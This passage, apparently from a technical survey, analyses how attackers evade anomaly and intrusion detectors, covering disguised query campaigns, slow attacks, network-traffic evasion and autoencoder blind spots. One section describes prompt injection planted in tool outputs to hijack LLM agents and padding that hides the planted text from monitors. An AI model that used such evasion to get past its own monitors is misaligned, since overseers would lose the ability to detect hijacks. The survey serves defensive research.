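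| Questions asked | Gain in test accuracy, percentage points | Campaigns detected per week |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from a public mathematics collection | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half such problems, half ordinary users' questions | 7.6 | 57% |
| Ordinary users' questions, chosen to favour mathematics | 2.2 | 4% |
| Mathematics problems rewritten to sound like ordinary users | 4.4 | About 0% |

More disguise usually means less benefit, but rewriting the questions gives the attacker a larger gain and better concealment than selecting ordinary ones. An attacker that discovered only the selection method would overestimate how much gain it must give up to hide. Even the rewritten questions provide only 42% of the gain from the undisguised ones.

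Khilar's main experiments concern timing. A campaign spreads its questions over many accounts, and a program decides which account to use next. For example, eight workers might take turns through a list of 40 accounts, with each worker waiting for an answer before sending another question. Neighbouring accounts on the list then tend to be active together, and the total number of active accounts stays unusually steady. The seller can detect these patterns without reading the questions.

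To measure the cost of hiding them, Khilar simulated an attacker who knows all the detectors and added the traffic to records from 3,069 real accounts. The attacker had 40 accounts, and the seller limited the number of questions per account. The percentages show how many questions each strategy sent compared with simply taking turns through the list:

| Strategy | 8 workers, 15 questions a minute per account | 8 workers, 3 a minute | 40 workers, 3 a minute |
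|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker keeps its own account | 98% | 61% | 83% |
| Same, with pauses like a real user's | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Questions sent at random times, at half the normal rate | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Each account kept for 100 questions | 87%, detected | 71%, detected | 79% |
| Taking turns, with random delays of up to 30 seconds | 49%, detected | 51%, detected | 65%, detected |

Giving each worker its own account barely reduces the attacker's question rate when the limit is loose. But with eight workers and the tighter limit, the attacker uses only eight of the 40 accounts and can send at most 24 questions a minute. Against a second set of real accounts, the attacker kept 55% of the original rate with this strategy. With the best disguise, the attacker therefore kept 55% to 61% of the original rate when both workers and questions per account were scarce, and 83% to 87% with 40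 workers.

By adding random delays, the attacker lost up to half the questions and still didn't hide the pattern. Changing a feature that the detector doesn't depend on can make an attack much less effective without helping it avoid detection.

These percentages are the best results from a fixed list of strategies, so a strategy outside the list might lose less of the attack's effect. The losses also depend on a shortage of workers that real campaigns may not face. Khilar cites one seller's report of a network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. An attacker can recover the lost speed by paying for more accounts and workers.

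No timing detector can catch an attacker who uses one account per worker without also flagging honest customers who run automated jobs the same way. Khilar proves this by showing that the attacker and these customers produce identical patterns. This is an extreme case of the pairing argument in the previous section, because every attack has an exact benign counterpart.

### Slow attacks and accumulated evidence

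An attacker who can't reduce the total can spread it over a longer period. Each event then looks more benign, but the defender has more events to examine.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, observe that an attacker who manipulates an industrial plant's sensors or controls can choose any level of damage along a continuous range. They therefore ask how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and plot this amount against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less undetected damage.

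Stateless detectors judge each reading separately, while stateful ones remember earlier readings. Memory can help detect errors that are too small to flag individually. Suppose a detector predicts each reading, and benign prediction errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A stateless detector that flags errors larger than 3 raises a false alarm about once in 370 readings. An attacker who controls the sensor can report a value that is wrong by exactly 3 every time without being flagged, and the errors add up to 300 after 100 readings.

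A stateful detector might keep a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each error r:

new S = max(0, old S + |r| − 1)

The stateful detector raises an alarm when its running total, S, exceeds 5. With these settings, it raises fewer false alarms than the stateless detector. A constant error of 3 adds 2 to S at each reading and causes an alarm at the third. To remain undetected for 100 readings, the attacker must keep the sum of the errors at or below 105, about a third of what the stateless detector allows.

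The defender can hold the attacker to less than 105 by using the direction of each error, which this detector ignores. Benign errors point both ways and largely cancel out, so the signed sum of 100 of them has a standard deviation of only 10. If the attacker always pushes in the same direction, a sum of 105 is more than ten standard deviations from zero.

The same calculation applies to theft. Suppose an account's daily spending varies independently around a known average, with a standard deviation of $100, and a thief takes an extra $20 a day. The bank checks total spending after a given number of days and flags any total above the 99th percentile of benign totals.

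| Days | Total stolen | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 2% |
| 25 | $500 | 9% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 37% |
| 400 | $8,000 | 95% |

The stolen total grows in proportion to the number of days, n, but the random variation in total spending grows only with √n. If the daily theft is δ standard deviations of daily spending, total spending after n days is on average δ√n of its own standard deviations above the benign average. In this example δ is 0.2, so total spending is 1 standard deviation too high after 25 days and 4 after 400.

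Information theory gives a limit for any detector, however it combines the events. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of attack events from benign ones. This is the average, over attack events, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each event is under an attack than under benign activity. D is zero if the two are identical. For n independent events, every detector satisfies:

false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

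The divergences of independent events add up, so n events with divergence D each have a total divergence of nD. Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on error rates.

In the theft example, D is δ²/2, so the right-hand side is 1 − δ√n/2. After 25 days it is 0.5, so any detector's two error rates must add up to at least 50%. The best possible detector's add up to 62%, so the bound is somewhat loose. After 100 days the bound is zero and is no longer useful to the defender, although the best detector's error rates still add up to 32%.

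To stay hidden as n grows, the thief must reduce δ in proportion to 1/√n. The stolen total is proportional to δn, so it can grow only in proportion to √n. If the thief keeps the total one standard deviation above its benign average, 100 days yield $1,000 and 400 days yield $2,000. Stealing $10,000 takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

The square-root law of covert communication follows the same pattern. A sender who wants to hide the existence of a radio message from someone measuring the noise can reliably transmit only a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. At low power, the number of bits per use is proportional to the signal's power, while the divergence per use is proportional to the power squared. To keep the total divergence from growing with n, the sender must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n. A sender who tries to transmit much more will either reveal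 the message or make it too faint for the receiver to decode.

Under the law, a patient attacker can eventually steal any amount or send a message of any length, but the average rate falls towards zero over time. This deters attackers who need quick results more than those who can wait for years.

The law also depends on several assumptions, and attackers can benefit when these are false. One is that each attack event differs at least slightly from benign activity. If D is zero, evidence never accumulates. Khilar's strategy of using one account per worker makes D zero for timing, so watching for longer doesn't help. At the other extreme, a single event that never occurs in benign activity can reveal the attack immediately.

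Another assumption is that the defender knows exactly what benign activity looks like. Suppose the bank estimates average daily spending from only 100 earlier days, with a standard error of $10. A theft of $20 a day then raises the average by only two standard errors, however long it continues, so the thief can steal in proportion to n rather than √n. A detector that keeps updating its estimate of normal behaviour may even come to count the theft as normal. NOS-Gate updates its averages slowly and limits sudden shifts, but Bilal and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation of those averages to future work.

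The defender must also keep the evidence. NOS-Gate's running score fades when a flow returns to normal, so an attacker can wait between bursts. Keeping evidence for longer would make waiting less effective, but it would also require more storage and make the detector react to harmless changes in people's habits.

Finally, the defender has to know which events belong together. Suppose the thief takes $10 a day from each of 100 accounts for 100 days, for a total of $100,000. Each account's total is only one standard deviation too high, but the combined total of the 100 accounts is ten standard deviations too high, so a bank that knew which accounts to add up would easily notice. If the bank adds up all of its million accounts instead, the theft raises the total by only a tenth of a standard deviation. NOS-Gate has the same weakness because it scores each flow separately. Bilal and colleagues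 acknowledge that an attacker could spread activity over many short flows, but they don't test it.

Khilar derives how many accounts an attacker needs for this kind of spreading. If each question provides evidence ε, a content monitor's evidence against an account after v questions is about ε√v standard deviations. With ε at 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 4, an account can ask 1,600 questions before the monitor flags it, so a campaign of 160,000 questions needs at least 100 accounts. If the attacker has only 40 workers, they must switch to new accounts at least 60 times in total, and each switch leaves a small trace in the timing. With 100 workers, the attacker can avoid switching.

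The seller can use those traces to decide which accounts to examine together. Once a content filter has identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method ranks all the others by how well their timing fits the campaign. After 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen unrelated one at least 94% of the time for four common ways of dividing questions among accounts. The method does less well against an attacker who expects it. When a campaign cycled through its list of accounts, two seconds of random delay reduced this probability from 91–97% to 69%.

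## Which attack classes resist evasion in tests

In tests on network traffic, most floods get past a detector trained only on benign data, even without disguise. Some detectors trained on labelled attacks are about as hard to evade with a quiet intrusion as with a flood. These results contradict much of what the attacks' behaviour suggests. Floods and port scans produce bursts of odd traffic, so they should lie far from benign data and be hard to disguise. An intruder who has guessed a password can behave much like the account's owner, so a quiet intrusion should be easy to hide.

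### What benign-only detectors catch before any disguise

Zaro ran an isolation forest and an autoencoder on six families of unmodified attacks, with each detector set to a 1% false-positive rate. The table also gives the AUROC, a ranking measure that doesn't depend on the threshold.

| Attack family | Isolation forest: caught | Isolation forest: AUROC | Autoencoder: caught | Autoencoder: AUROC |
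|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.3% | 88.4% | 4.7% | 85.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 88.3% | 0.6% | 95.9% |
| Port scan | 61.0% | 97.3% | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 1.7% | 74.7% | 4.5% | 78.0% |
| Web attack | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% |

The isolation forest scored a flood flow higher than a benign flow 88% of the time, but it detected almost none of the floods because they rarely scored higher than the most unusual 1% of benign flows. If every flood flow scored higher than exactly 88% of benign flows, the defender would have to flag 12% of benign traffic, or about 170,000 flows in this dataset, to catch them.

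The scores are probably low partly because each flow is measured separately. A flood may consist of thousands of connections that each look fairly ordinary, and the 82 features don't record how many other connections arrived at the same moment. A detector that measured total traffic, as in the earlier example of 2,000 machines, would be much more likely to detect the flood.

The AUROC figures also conflict with the common expectation. The isolation forest ranked web attacks, which are supposed to be quiet, as slightly more unusual than floods. This comparison is weak because each run tested only 32 web-attack flows, compared with 221 botnet flows and at least 2,000 flows from each of the other families.

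### Disguising attacks from benign-only detectors

Zaro also attacked these two detectors with the black-box search described earlier. At the largest budget, the attacker could multiply or divide a typical feature by about five. The isolation forest's detection rate fell from 10.5% to 0.5%, and the autoencoder's from 4.6% to 2.9%.

These averages cover all the attacks, but they also put an upper limit on the detection rate for port scans. If six families average 0.5%, their detection rates add up to 3%, so the isolation forest caught at most 3% of the disguised scans. Weighting the average by the number of flows gives a similar limit. The forest had caught 61% of scans before the disguise, so at most about one in twenty of those was still detected afterward. Port scans were the only family this detector had readily detected, and a large budget hid nearly all of them.

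The autoencoder kept more than half of its detections, but it had few to begin with. The share of attacks a detector catches after disguise is the share it caught before, multiplied by the survival rate, which is the fraction of detections that remain. A detector that catches 5% of attacks and loses none to evasion therefore catches fewer disguised attacks than one that catches 60% and loses half. Neither detector caught any password guessing or web attacks, so no survival rate can be calculated for those classes.

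A test of timing changes illustrates a different difficulty. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* covers port scans, service detection (asking which programs a machine runs) and ARP spoofing, in which an attacker on a local network impersonates another device. The traffic came from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The study used PANDA, an attack framework by Swain and colleagues, which works as follows:

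1. It writes each packet's time gap, addresses, ports and length as 235 bits.
2. It stacks 235 packets to make a square black-and-white image.
3. It trains an autoencoder on images of benign traffic and flags images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.
4. It alters only the 32 columns that hold the time gaps, in the direction that reduces the rebuilding error.

The altered images scored clearly differently from the originals. But when the researchers converted them to packet files and read the files back in, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values. A packet file stores times in whole microseconds, and each packet must come after the one before it, so the conversion undid some of the changes. The attack's formula also suggests that the altered images could contain values impossible in a real time gap, because the study changed each pixel by up to 0.5, which can turn a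 bit of 0 or 1 into one half.

The attack could be disguised with little effort in the image, but most of that disguise was lost in the packets. An attacker who searched directly among possible time gaps might find another.

### Disguising attacks from detectors trained on labels

Detectors that have seen labelled examples of an attack are much harder to evade with small changes to it. Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks on benign traffic and all six attack families. The budget was a maximum change per feature, measured in standard deviations of the feature's logarithm. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double or halve a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 allows the fivefold changes described above. The table gives the lowest detection rate that any of the attack methods achieved:

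| Detector | No change | Budget of 0.2 | Budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% |

A weak attack search could explain the strong results for the two tree-based detectors. Their scores jump at the trees' split points and stay flat in between, so an attack that tries only the two ends of a feature's permitted range may miss a value between them that would evade detection. Zaro added a search that tries values just on either side of the split points, and the results changed little.

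An exact search then determined whether evasion was possible for most flows. It follows the method of Kantchelian and colleagues and expresses the trees' splits, the permitted changes and the alarm threshold as one set of equations and inequalities. If a solver proves that the set has no solution, the flow has a certificate that no permitted change can evade the detector. At a budget of 0.2, at least 99.8% of flows had certificates with the random forest, and practically all did with XGBoost. At 0.5, at least 98.8% had them with the random forest and at least 99.3% with XGBoost. In roughly 20,000 searches, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

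The certificates hold only for changes to the 42 features that the attacker controls. Zaro suggests that the trees resist evasion because many of their splits use the other 40 features, such as the server's replies, but does not test this explanation.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. It identifies seven features in CIC-IDS2017 that can each separate attacks from benign flows with more than 97% accuracy using a single cut-off. Four of the seven measure the size of the server's replies.

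If the trees do depend on reply sizes, they resist evasion only as long as the attacker can't influence those sizes. A web attacker may be able to, for example by requesting a page of a different length. Nassiri and colleagues removed the seven features and let the attacker change all 75 that remained, and XGBoost did much worse. At a budget of 0.3, optimised changes reversed at least 38% of its correct verdicts. They also trained it on only 2,000 flows, compared with about 120,000 in Zaro's experiment, and measured the budget on a different scale, so the missing features may account for only part of the difference.

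The perturbation results don't include detection rates for individual attack families, but the averages limit how low any family's rate could be. With each family weighted equally, the random forest's detection rate averaged 99.5% at budgets up to 0.2, and XGBoost's 99.4%. Even if every miss came from a single family, the forest would have caught about 97% of that family and XGBoost about 96%. Against these two detectors, web attacks and botnet traffic were therefore nearly as hard to disguise as floods.

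The neural networks fit the common expectation better. Zaro reports that they were least robust on botnet traffic and web attacks. The black-box search used 2,253 flows per run, which matches 500 from each of the four larger families plus all the botnet and web-attack flows. With those weights, the published averages imply that roughly a third of botnet and web-attack flows evaded the networks at a budget of 0.2, if the networks were equally weak on both families. For the larger families, the figure is 2% to 6%. This estimate is rough and depends heavily on very few web-attack flows.

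The main result held in two further checks. Most of the altered flows broke arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration, but recalculating the dependent features after every step barely changed the detection rates. When Zaro trained on the earlier part of each family's traffic and tested on the later part, detection at a budget of 0.2 was still about 98% for both tree-based detectors but fell to 80% for the convolutional network.

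### Attacks missing from the training data

The same detectors often failed when an attack was new to them rather than disguised. Zaro removed one family at a time from the training data, retrained all four detectors, and tested them on unmodified flows from the missing family:

| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
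| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The transformer caught 94.6% of disguised versions of known attacks but only 22.8% of new kinds of attack. A disguised flow stays close to the original attack, so a detector that has learned to recognise a wide area around that attack will still catch it. A new kind of attack can start anywhere, including in areas the detector has learned to treat as benign. Zaro concludes that researchers shouldn't use disguised versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones.

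Every detector trained on other attacks caught the distributed floods, probably because they resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks in the training data. Port scans were among the hardest attacks for these detectors to recognise, but the isolation forest, which had never seen any attack, caught 61% of them. The isolation forest caught only 0.3% of denial-of-service attacks, while the random forest caught 98.8%. The order of difficulty among attack families therefore depends on the kind of detector.

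Results for a single attack family can also depend on random choices in sampling and training. Across five runs that differed only in those choices, the random forest caught 81% to 85% of unfamiliar port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three.

The order also does not always carry over to another network. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset, XGBoost caught every flow of unfamiliar password guessing, compared with 4.2% on the earlier one. Port scans and web attacks remained difficult to detect. The random forest caught about half of each, and XGBoost caught less than a fifth.

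*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* gives some evidence for the expected difference in detection between high-volume attacks and quieter ones. XGBoost trained on a network where most attacks were floods and password guessing caught only 3.9% of attacks on another network, where exploits and probes were more common. When the training and test networks were swapped, it caught 87% of attacks but also flagged 27% of benign flows. The study suggests that the first classifier had learned to equate attacks with high volume. However, it didn't record detection by attack type, which would have tested this, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

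### Hijacked AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as email programs and databases. An attacker can take control of an agent by tampering with what it sends to a tool or what the tool returns. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on labelled sessions and tested them on tasks that were absent from the training data. One of them, a neural network that treats each session as a graph of linked tool calls, gave these results in a single run:

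| What the attacker altered | Sessions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inputs and outputs | 527 | 87% |
| Tool outputs only | 77 | 82% |
| Tool inputs only | 57 | 37% |

The detector flagged 37% of altered inputs, a modest result given that it also flagged about one in nine benign sessions over three runs. With only 57 sessions, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 25% and 50%.

An attack that alters an input may only replace one file path with another. The call has to include the attacker's chosen file, but file paths look much alike, just as relabelling a single button barely changed the averages in AegisUI. A version of the detector that used only which tools the agent called and how long the responses were had an AUROC of 64%, compared with 92% for the version that used the text of the responses. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the benign ones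 from eight, so the detector may have succeeded partly by recognising that model's style.

These detection rates are for attackers who don't try to hide. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations, including Zavrak's, of detectors that read records of agents' tool calls, and found only one that tested adaptive attackers.

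Their own experiments include a simple disguise. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions in which some agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. They then added 1,200 characters to the planted text:

| Detector | Hijacks caught before | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 77% | 3% |
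| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 68% | 0% |
| Network that reads the text of each step | 80% | 53% |

In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter tool outputs, so the detectors learned to treat short outputs as suspicious. The attacker writes the planted text and can easily make it longer. This weakness comes from the training data. In AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by real agents, padding instead slightly raised logistic regression's detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues measured only the effect on the detectors, so they don't know whether agents would still follow the padded instructions.

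A detector might do better to look for the hijack's goal, since a hijacked agent has to do something for the attacker, such as sending money or data. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge from the user's request and the agent's actions whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. The model doesn't receive the tools' outputs, so padding them can't affect its judgment unless the padding changes what the agent does.

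On AgentDojo, the monitor caught 90% of successful hijacks and flagged 17% of benign sessions when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% and flagged 4%. False alarms were more common on AgentDrift, at 22% and 31% of benign sessions for the two models, respectively. Abbasi and colleagues did not test attackers who choose actions that look like part of the user's task, such as sending money to a payee with a familiar name. Testing such attackers would show whether the monitor's advantage holds when attackers try to evade it.

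### How the design of a test affects the result

With a large enough budget, almost any change succeeds, even a random one. Nassiri and colleagues therefore compared each optimised change with random changes of the same maximum size. Besides XGBoost, they tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two large pretrained models that classify a flow by processing it together with a set of labelled examples.

On CIC-IDS2017, with a budget of 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the share of TabICL's verdicts that optimised changes reversed was 35 percentage points higher than the share that random changes reversed. At a budget of 0.5, the gap was 0.6 points, so most of the attack's apparent success at that budget came from TabICL's sensitivity to any change. On a second dataset, of traffic from household devices infected by botnets, the gap grew from 0.1 to 51 points as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.5.

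A small difference between random and optimised changes does not in itself favour the defender, because it means an attacker can do about as well without knowing anything about the detector. But randomly changing every feature usually produces a flow that no real packets could create, so success with random changes is weak evidence about real attacks. Nassiri and colleagues also count any reversed verdict as a success, whether the flow was malicious or benign, although an attacker gains nothing by making a benign flow look malicious.

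Zaro ran a similar control with a clearer result. At the largest budget, the convolutional network's detection rate was 96.7% under random changes and 18.7% under the black-box search. The network was therefore vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which an attacker would have to find.

The same numerical budget can also allow very different changes. Nassiri and colleagues measured features on their original scale, while Zaro used a logarithmic scale. Suppose flow durations have a standard deviation of 30 seconds. On the original scale, a budget of 0.2 standard deviations allows a change of 6 seconds, enough to make a 10-millisecond flow about 600 times longer. On the logarithmic scale, the same budget allows a typical feature to roughly double. The two studies' survival rates therefore can't be meaningfully compared at equal budgets.

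The sweep towards the benign average in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* has a different flaw. At full strength, it gives all 15,000 attack flows identical values on every changeable feature. XGBoost classifies the resulting point as benign, while RoBERTa, a language model that takes each flow as text, flags it as an attack. Their detection rates of 0% and 100% therefore each reflect one decision counted 15,000 times. The study draws no conclusions from full strength and treats strengths up to 0.7 as valid.

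The differences between attacks shrink well before that. At a strength of 0.7, any two attacks are 30% as far apart on the changeable features as they were before, apart from rounding. Most of the variation that distinguishes a flood from a quiet intrusion is gone, so a test at that strength is a poor measure of which is harder to disguise.

XGBoost caught 95% of attacks at a strength of 0.1, 45% at 0.2, 70% at 0.4 and 49% at 0.7, evidently because the path to the centre passes in and out of the benign region. An attacker whose budget allows a strength of 0.4 can stop at 0.2, so a larger budget can't raise the share caught. With a budget of 0.4, that share should be no higher than 45%, the lowest rate up to that point. RoBERTa caught at least 80% at every strength up to 0.7, but a search designed to evade RoBERTa might find a better route.

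A test can also leave out the attack's purpose. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues attacked detectors of theft and malfunction at electric vehicle charging stations. They designed each disguise against a substitute network, then applied it to the real targets. The detection rate of CatBoost, a tree-based model, fell from 92% to 69% at a budget of 0.31 and to 51% at 0.91.

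The anomalies in that dataset, however, were benign charging records to which earlier researchers had added random changes, so they involved no stolen electricity. Meskini and colleagues kept the altered values within valid ranges and left categories such as connector type alone, but an attacker in their test could succeed by undoing the anomaly completely. A real thief who did the same would report the correct amount of energy and have to pay for it.

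### Resistance by attack class

The table collects the results for each class, including the phishing and industrial tests from earlier sections. "Labelled trees" means the random forest and XGBoost after training on that class, tested against an attacker whose budget allows doubling or halving a typical feature.

| Attack class | What its purpose fixes | Measured resistance | Strength of evidence |
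|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Total traffic reaching the target | Labelled trees caught at least 96%. Benign-only detectors caught less than 5% even without a disguise. | Good for labelled trees on one dataset, with exact search. No test of a detector that measures total traffic. |
| Port scans | Number of ports tried | Labelled trees caught at least 96%. The isolation forest caught 61% before disguise and at most 3% after fivefold changes. | Moderate. The limit of 3% is inferred from an average, and the changes were made to features rather than packets. |
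| Password guessing | Number of guesses | Labelled trees caught at least 96%. Benign-only detectors caught none. | Good for labelled trees on one dataset. Nothing to measure for benign-only detectors. |
| Botnet traffic | Contact with whoever controls the infected machines | Labelled trees caught at least 96%. Neural networks may have missed about a third. | Weak, with 221 flows per run. |
| Web attacks | The malicious request, which flow features don't record | Similar to botnet traffic for labelled detectors. Benign-only detectors caught none. | Very weak, with 32 flows per run. |
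| Phishing sites | A page that collects the victim's details | About a quarter of detected sites survived a budget of 2, and 2% or 3% survived a budget of 4. | Good for a 2015 collection, but the prices are estimates. |
| Sabotage of a water system | Physical damage, but not what a compromised sensor reports | Falsifying 4 of 82 sensors cut detection from 68% to 12%. | Moderate. Data from a real test plant, but one type of detector. |
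| Agents with altered tool inputs | The attacker's target must appear in the call | 37% caught without any disguise. Evasion untested. | Weak, with 57 sessions in one run. |
| Agents that obey planted instructions | An action that serves the attacker | Padding cut one detector from 68% to 0%. A monitor of actions caught about 90%, with no attempt at evasion. | Weak. Synthetic sessions for the padding test, and no check that padded instructions still work. |

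## Why some distant attacks still get through

An attack can be far from every recorded benign input and still evade the detector. The detector may give low anomaly scores to inputs unlike its training data, or an edit that uses little of the attacker's budget may move the attack a long way. The attacker may also have shifted the benign region by adding to the training data.

### Inputs that an autoencoder rebuilds too well

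An autoencoder can detect anomalies only if it reconstructs them less accurately than benign inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this condition can fail at any distance from the training data.

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. A PCA detector keeps an input's position along those directions, discards the rest, and uses the size of the discarded part as the anomaly score. If an input lies exactly on the line or plane that those directions form, there is nothing to discard, and the score is zero however far the input is from the benign data.

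In the earlier example of packets and bytes, PCA with one direction keeps the rising diagonal. The enormous flow at (6, 6) lies on that diagonal, so it scores zero, and so would a flow at (600, 600). At a 1% false-positive rate, the benign region is an endless strip that extends 0.81 units to either side of the diagonal, whereas the Mahalanobis detector's ellipse stopped 4.18 units from the centre along the diagonal.

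The strip also removes the protection that a fixed feature gave. If the attack needs the first feature to stay at 4, no value of the second feature gets it past the Mahalanobis detector, but any value between about 2.85 and 5.15 gets it past the PCA detector.

A fully trained autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same line or plane as PCA, so the proof covers it too. Most autoencoders are nonlinear, and Bouman and Heskes rely on a constructed case and experiments for these. In the constructed case, all benign points lie on a diagonal, and the network learns to copy any point on it, including points far beyond the data. Bouman and Heskes then trained small networks on two-feature datasets with one or two clusters or with points scattered around a parabola. They observed the same kind of failure even though every network's narrowest layer had only one unit. An autoencoder can also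 rebuild inputs in the empty space between two benign clusters.

A distant input is unlikely to score low by accident. If a PCA detector reduces 82 features to 8, a random direction has about 95% of its length outside the part that the detector keeps, which produces a high score. Low scores for distant inputs matter more when an attacker searches for such inputs, or when the attack scales up benign activity in proportion, as a large theft of data might.

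A designer can easily repair a PCA detector by also scoring how far an input lies along the directions that the detector keeps, relative to the benign spread. In the two-feature example, this gives the Mahalanobis distance, which flags (6, 6).

The same repair is less reliable with a neural network, because the network may compress a strange input to almost the same numbers as a benign one. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities among the compressed values don't always reveal an anomaly. They also discuss adding a memory module to the autoencoder, which limits the problem but makes the network rebuild inputs much less accurately. Checking that each feature is within its benign range would catch (600, 600) but miss an input in the gap between two clusters.

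### Attackers who include the detector in their search

A detector may flag distant inputs reliably in ordinary tests but fail once an attacker searches for inputs with low anomaly scores. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) showed this for image classifiers. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles must give one of those ten labels to any picture, even one of a handwritten digit. The detectors in the study flag an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low.

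These detectors caught close to 85% of unfamiliar images. Sehwag and colleagues then altered such images, within a distance limit, to make the classifier confident in a label of their choice. In the worst case, the detectors missed 99.8% of the altered images. The changes made the images no more like animals or vehicles, but raised the classifier's average confidence in one set of examples from 0.53 to 1.00.

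Confidence is a poor measure of distance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* tests this with an attacker that must change a correctly labeled photograph by at least a set amount without changing the classifier's label. When the change reached 12 units of straight-line distance in pixel values, the classifier still gave every image its original label, but five volunteers identified the subject in only 9% of their trials. A detector that measures distance directly might do better than one that relies on confidence.

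Two detectors that use the classifier's outputs flagged none of these images. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance between features from the classifier's next-to-last layer, flagged all of them with a threshold that allowed a 5% false-positive rate on clean images. That result held for the convolutional networks in the study, but on a vision transformer the same type of detector caught at most half of the images.

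The study then gave the attacker a second aim. Besides keeping the label, the attacker tries to reduce the Mahalanobis distance, by minimising:

classification loss + λ × Mahalanobis distance

The classification loss is low when the classifier assigns high confidence to the original label, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector.

| λ | Images that kept their label | Size of the pixel change | Images flagged |
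|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12.02 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 12.05 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 12.06 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 12.06 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 12.07 | 0% |

Even the smallest weight was enough to evade the detector completely. The same images also passed a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to different photographs, so the attacker didn't need the exact detector, though the attack did use the classifier's parameters.

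The images stayed far from the originals in pixels, but the attacker needed almost no effort to move them close to benign images in the features the detector measures. However, the test is easier than most real evasion because the attacker begins with a benign photograph and the changed image doesn't have to do any harm.

A detector that used a separate covariance matrix for each class of image caught none of the adapted images when its threshold was set on photographs that hadn't been used to fit it. Its false-positive rate was then about 4%. When the threshold was set on the same photographs used to fit the detector, it flagged every adapted image at every value of λ, but it also flagged 77% of new clean photographs.

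This happens because a covariance matrix fits the data used to estimate it too closely. Suppose a designer estimates the matrix for 500 Gaussian features from 1,000 benign inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 500 for those inputs but about 1,000 for new benign inputs. A threshold that only 5% of the original inputs exceed will flag nearly every new benign input.

Setting the threshold on separate data avoids this false robustness, but it doesn't stop the attack. A designer can go further by training the detector on inputs that an attacker has already adapted. Sehwag and colleagues added a small number of altered unfamiliar images to the training data of classifiers already hardened against attack. This made the classifiers more robust, even to altered images from datasets left out of training. Béthune and colleagues' one-class network similarly trains on artificial points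 near its own boundary. Neither method guarantees that the detector will reject every distant input.

### Cheap edits that move an attack a long way

Attackers often mimic benign data by padding a malicious input with harmless material, such as ordinary words in a spam message or routine entries in a log. Padding works well against detectors that average features over an input, because it moves all the averages towards benign values at once.

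Suppose a detector averages the features of all the lines in a session's log, and the session has n lines. If the attacker adds m lines that match the benign average, the session's distance from the benign centre shrinks to n/(n + m) of its original value. In the first section's example, the attack started 10 units from the centre and the threshold was 3. The original lines must then make up at most 30% of the session, so the attacker needs at least seven benign lines for every three original ones. That ratio is the same whether the detector measures two features or 2,000. As with the transplanted Android code, distance in feature space can greatly overstate how much work evasion takes.

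Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *NLLog*, tested padding against a detector of anomalies in system logs. The detector works in four steps:

1. It rewrites each log line as a short English sentence that names the component, the event and its severity.
2. A small language model turns each sentence into 384 numbers.
3. The detector averages these numbers over the session, giving more weight to sentences with rare words.
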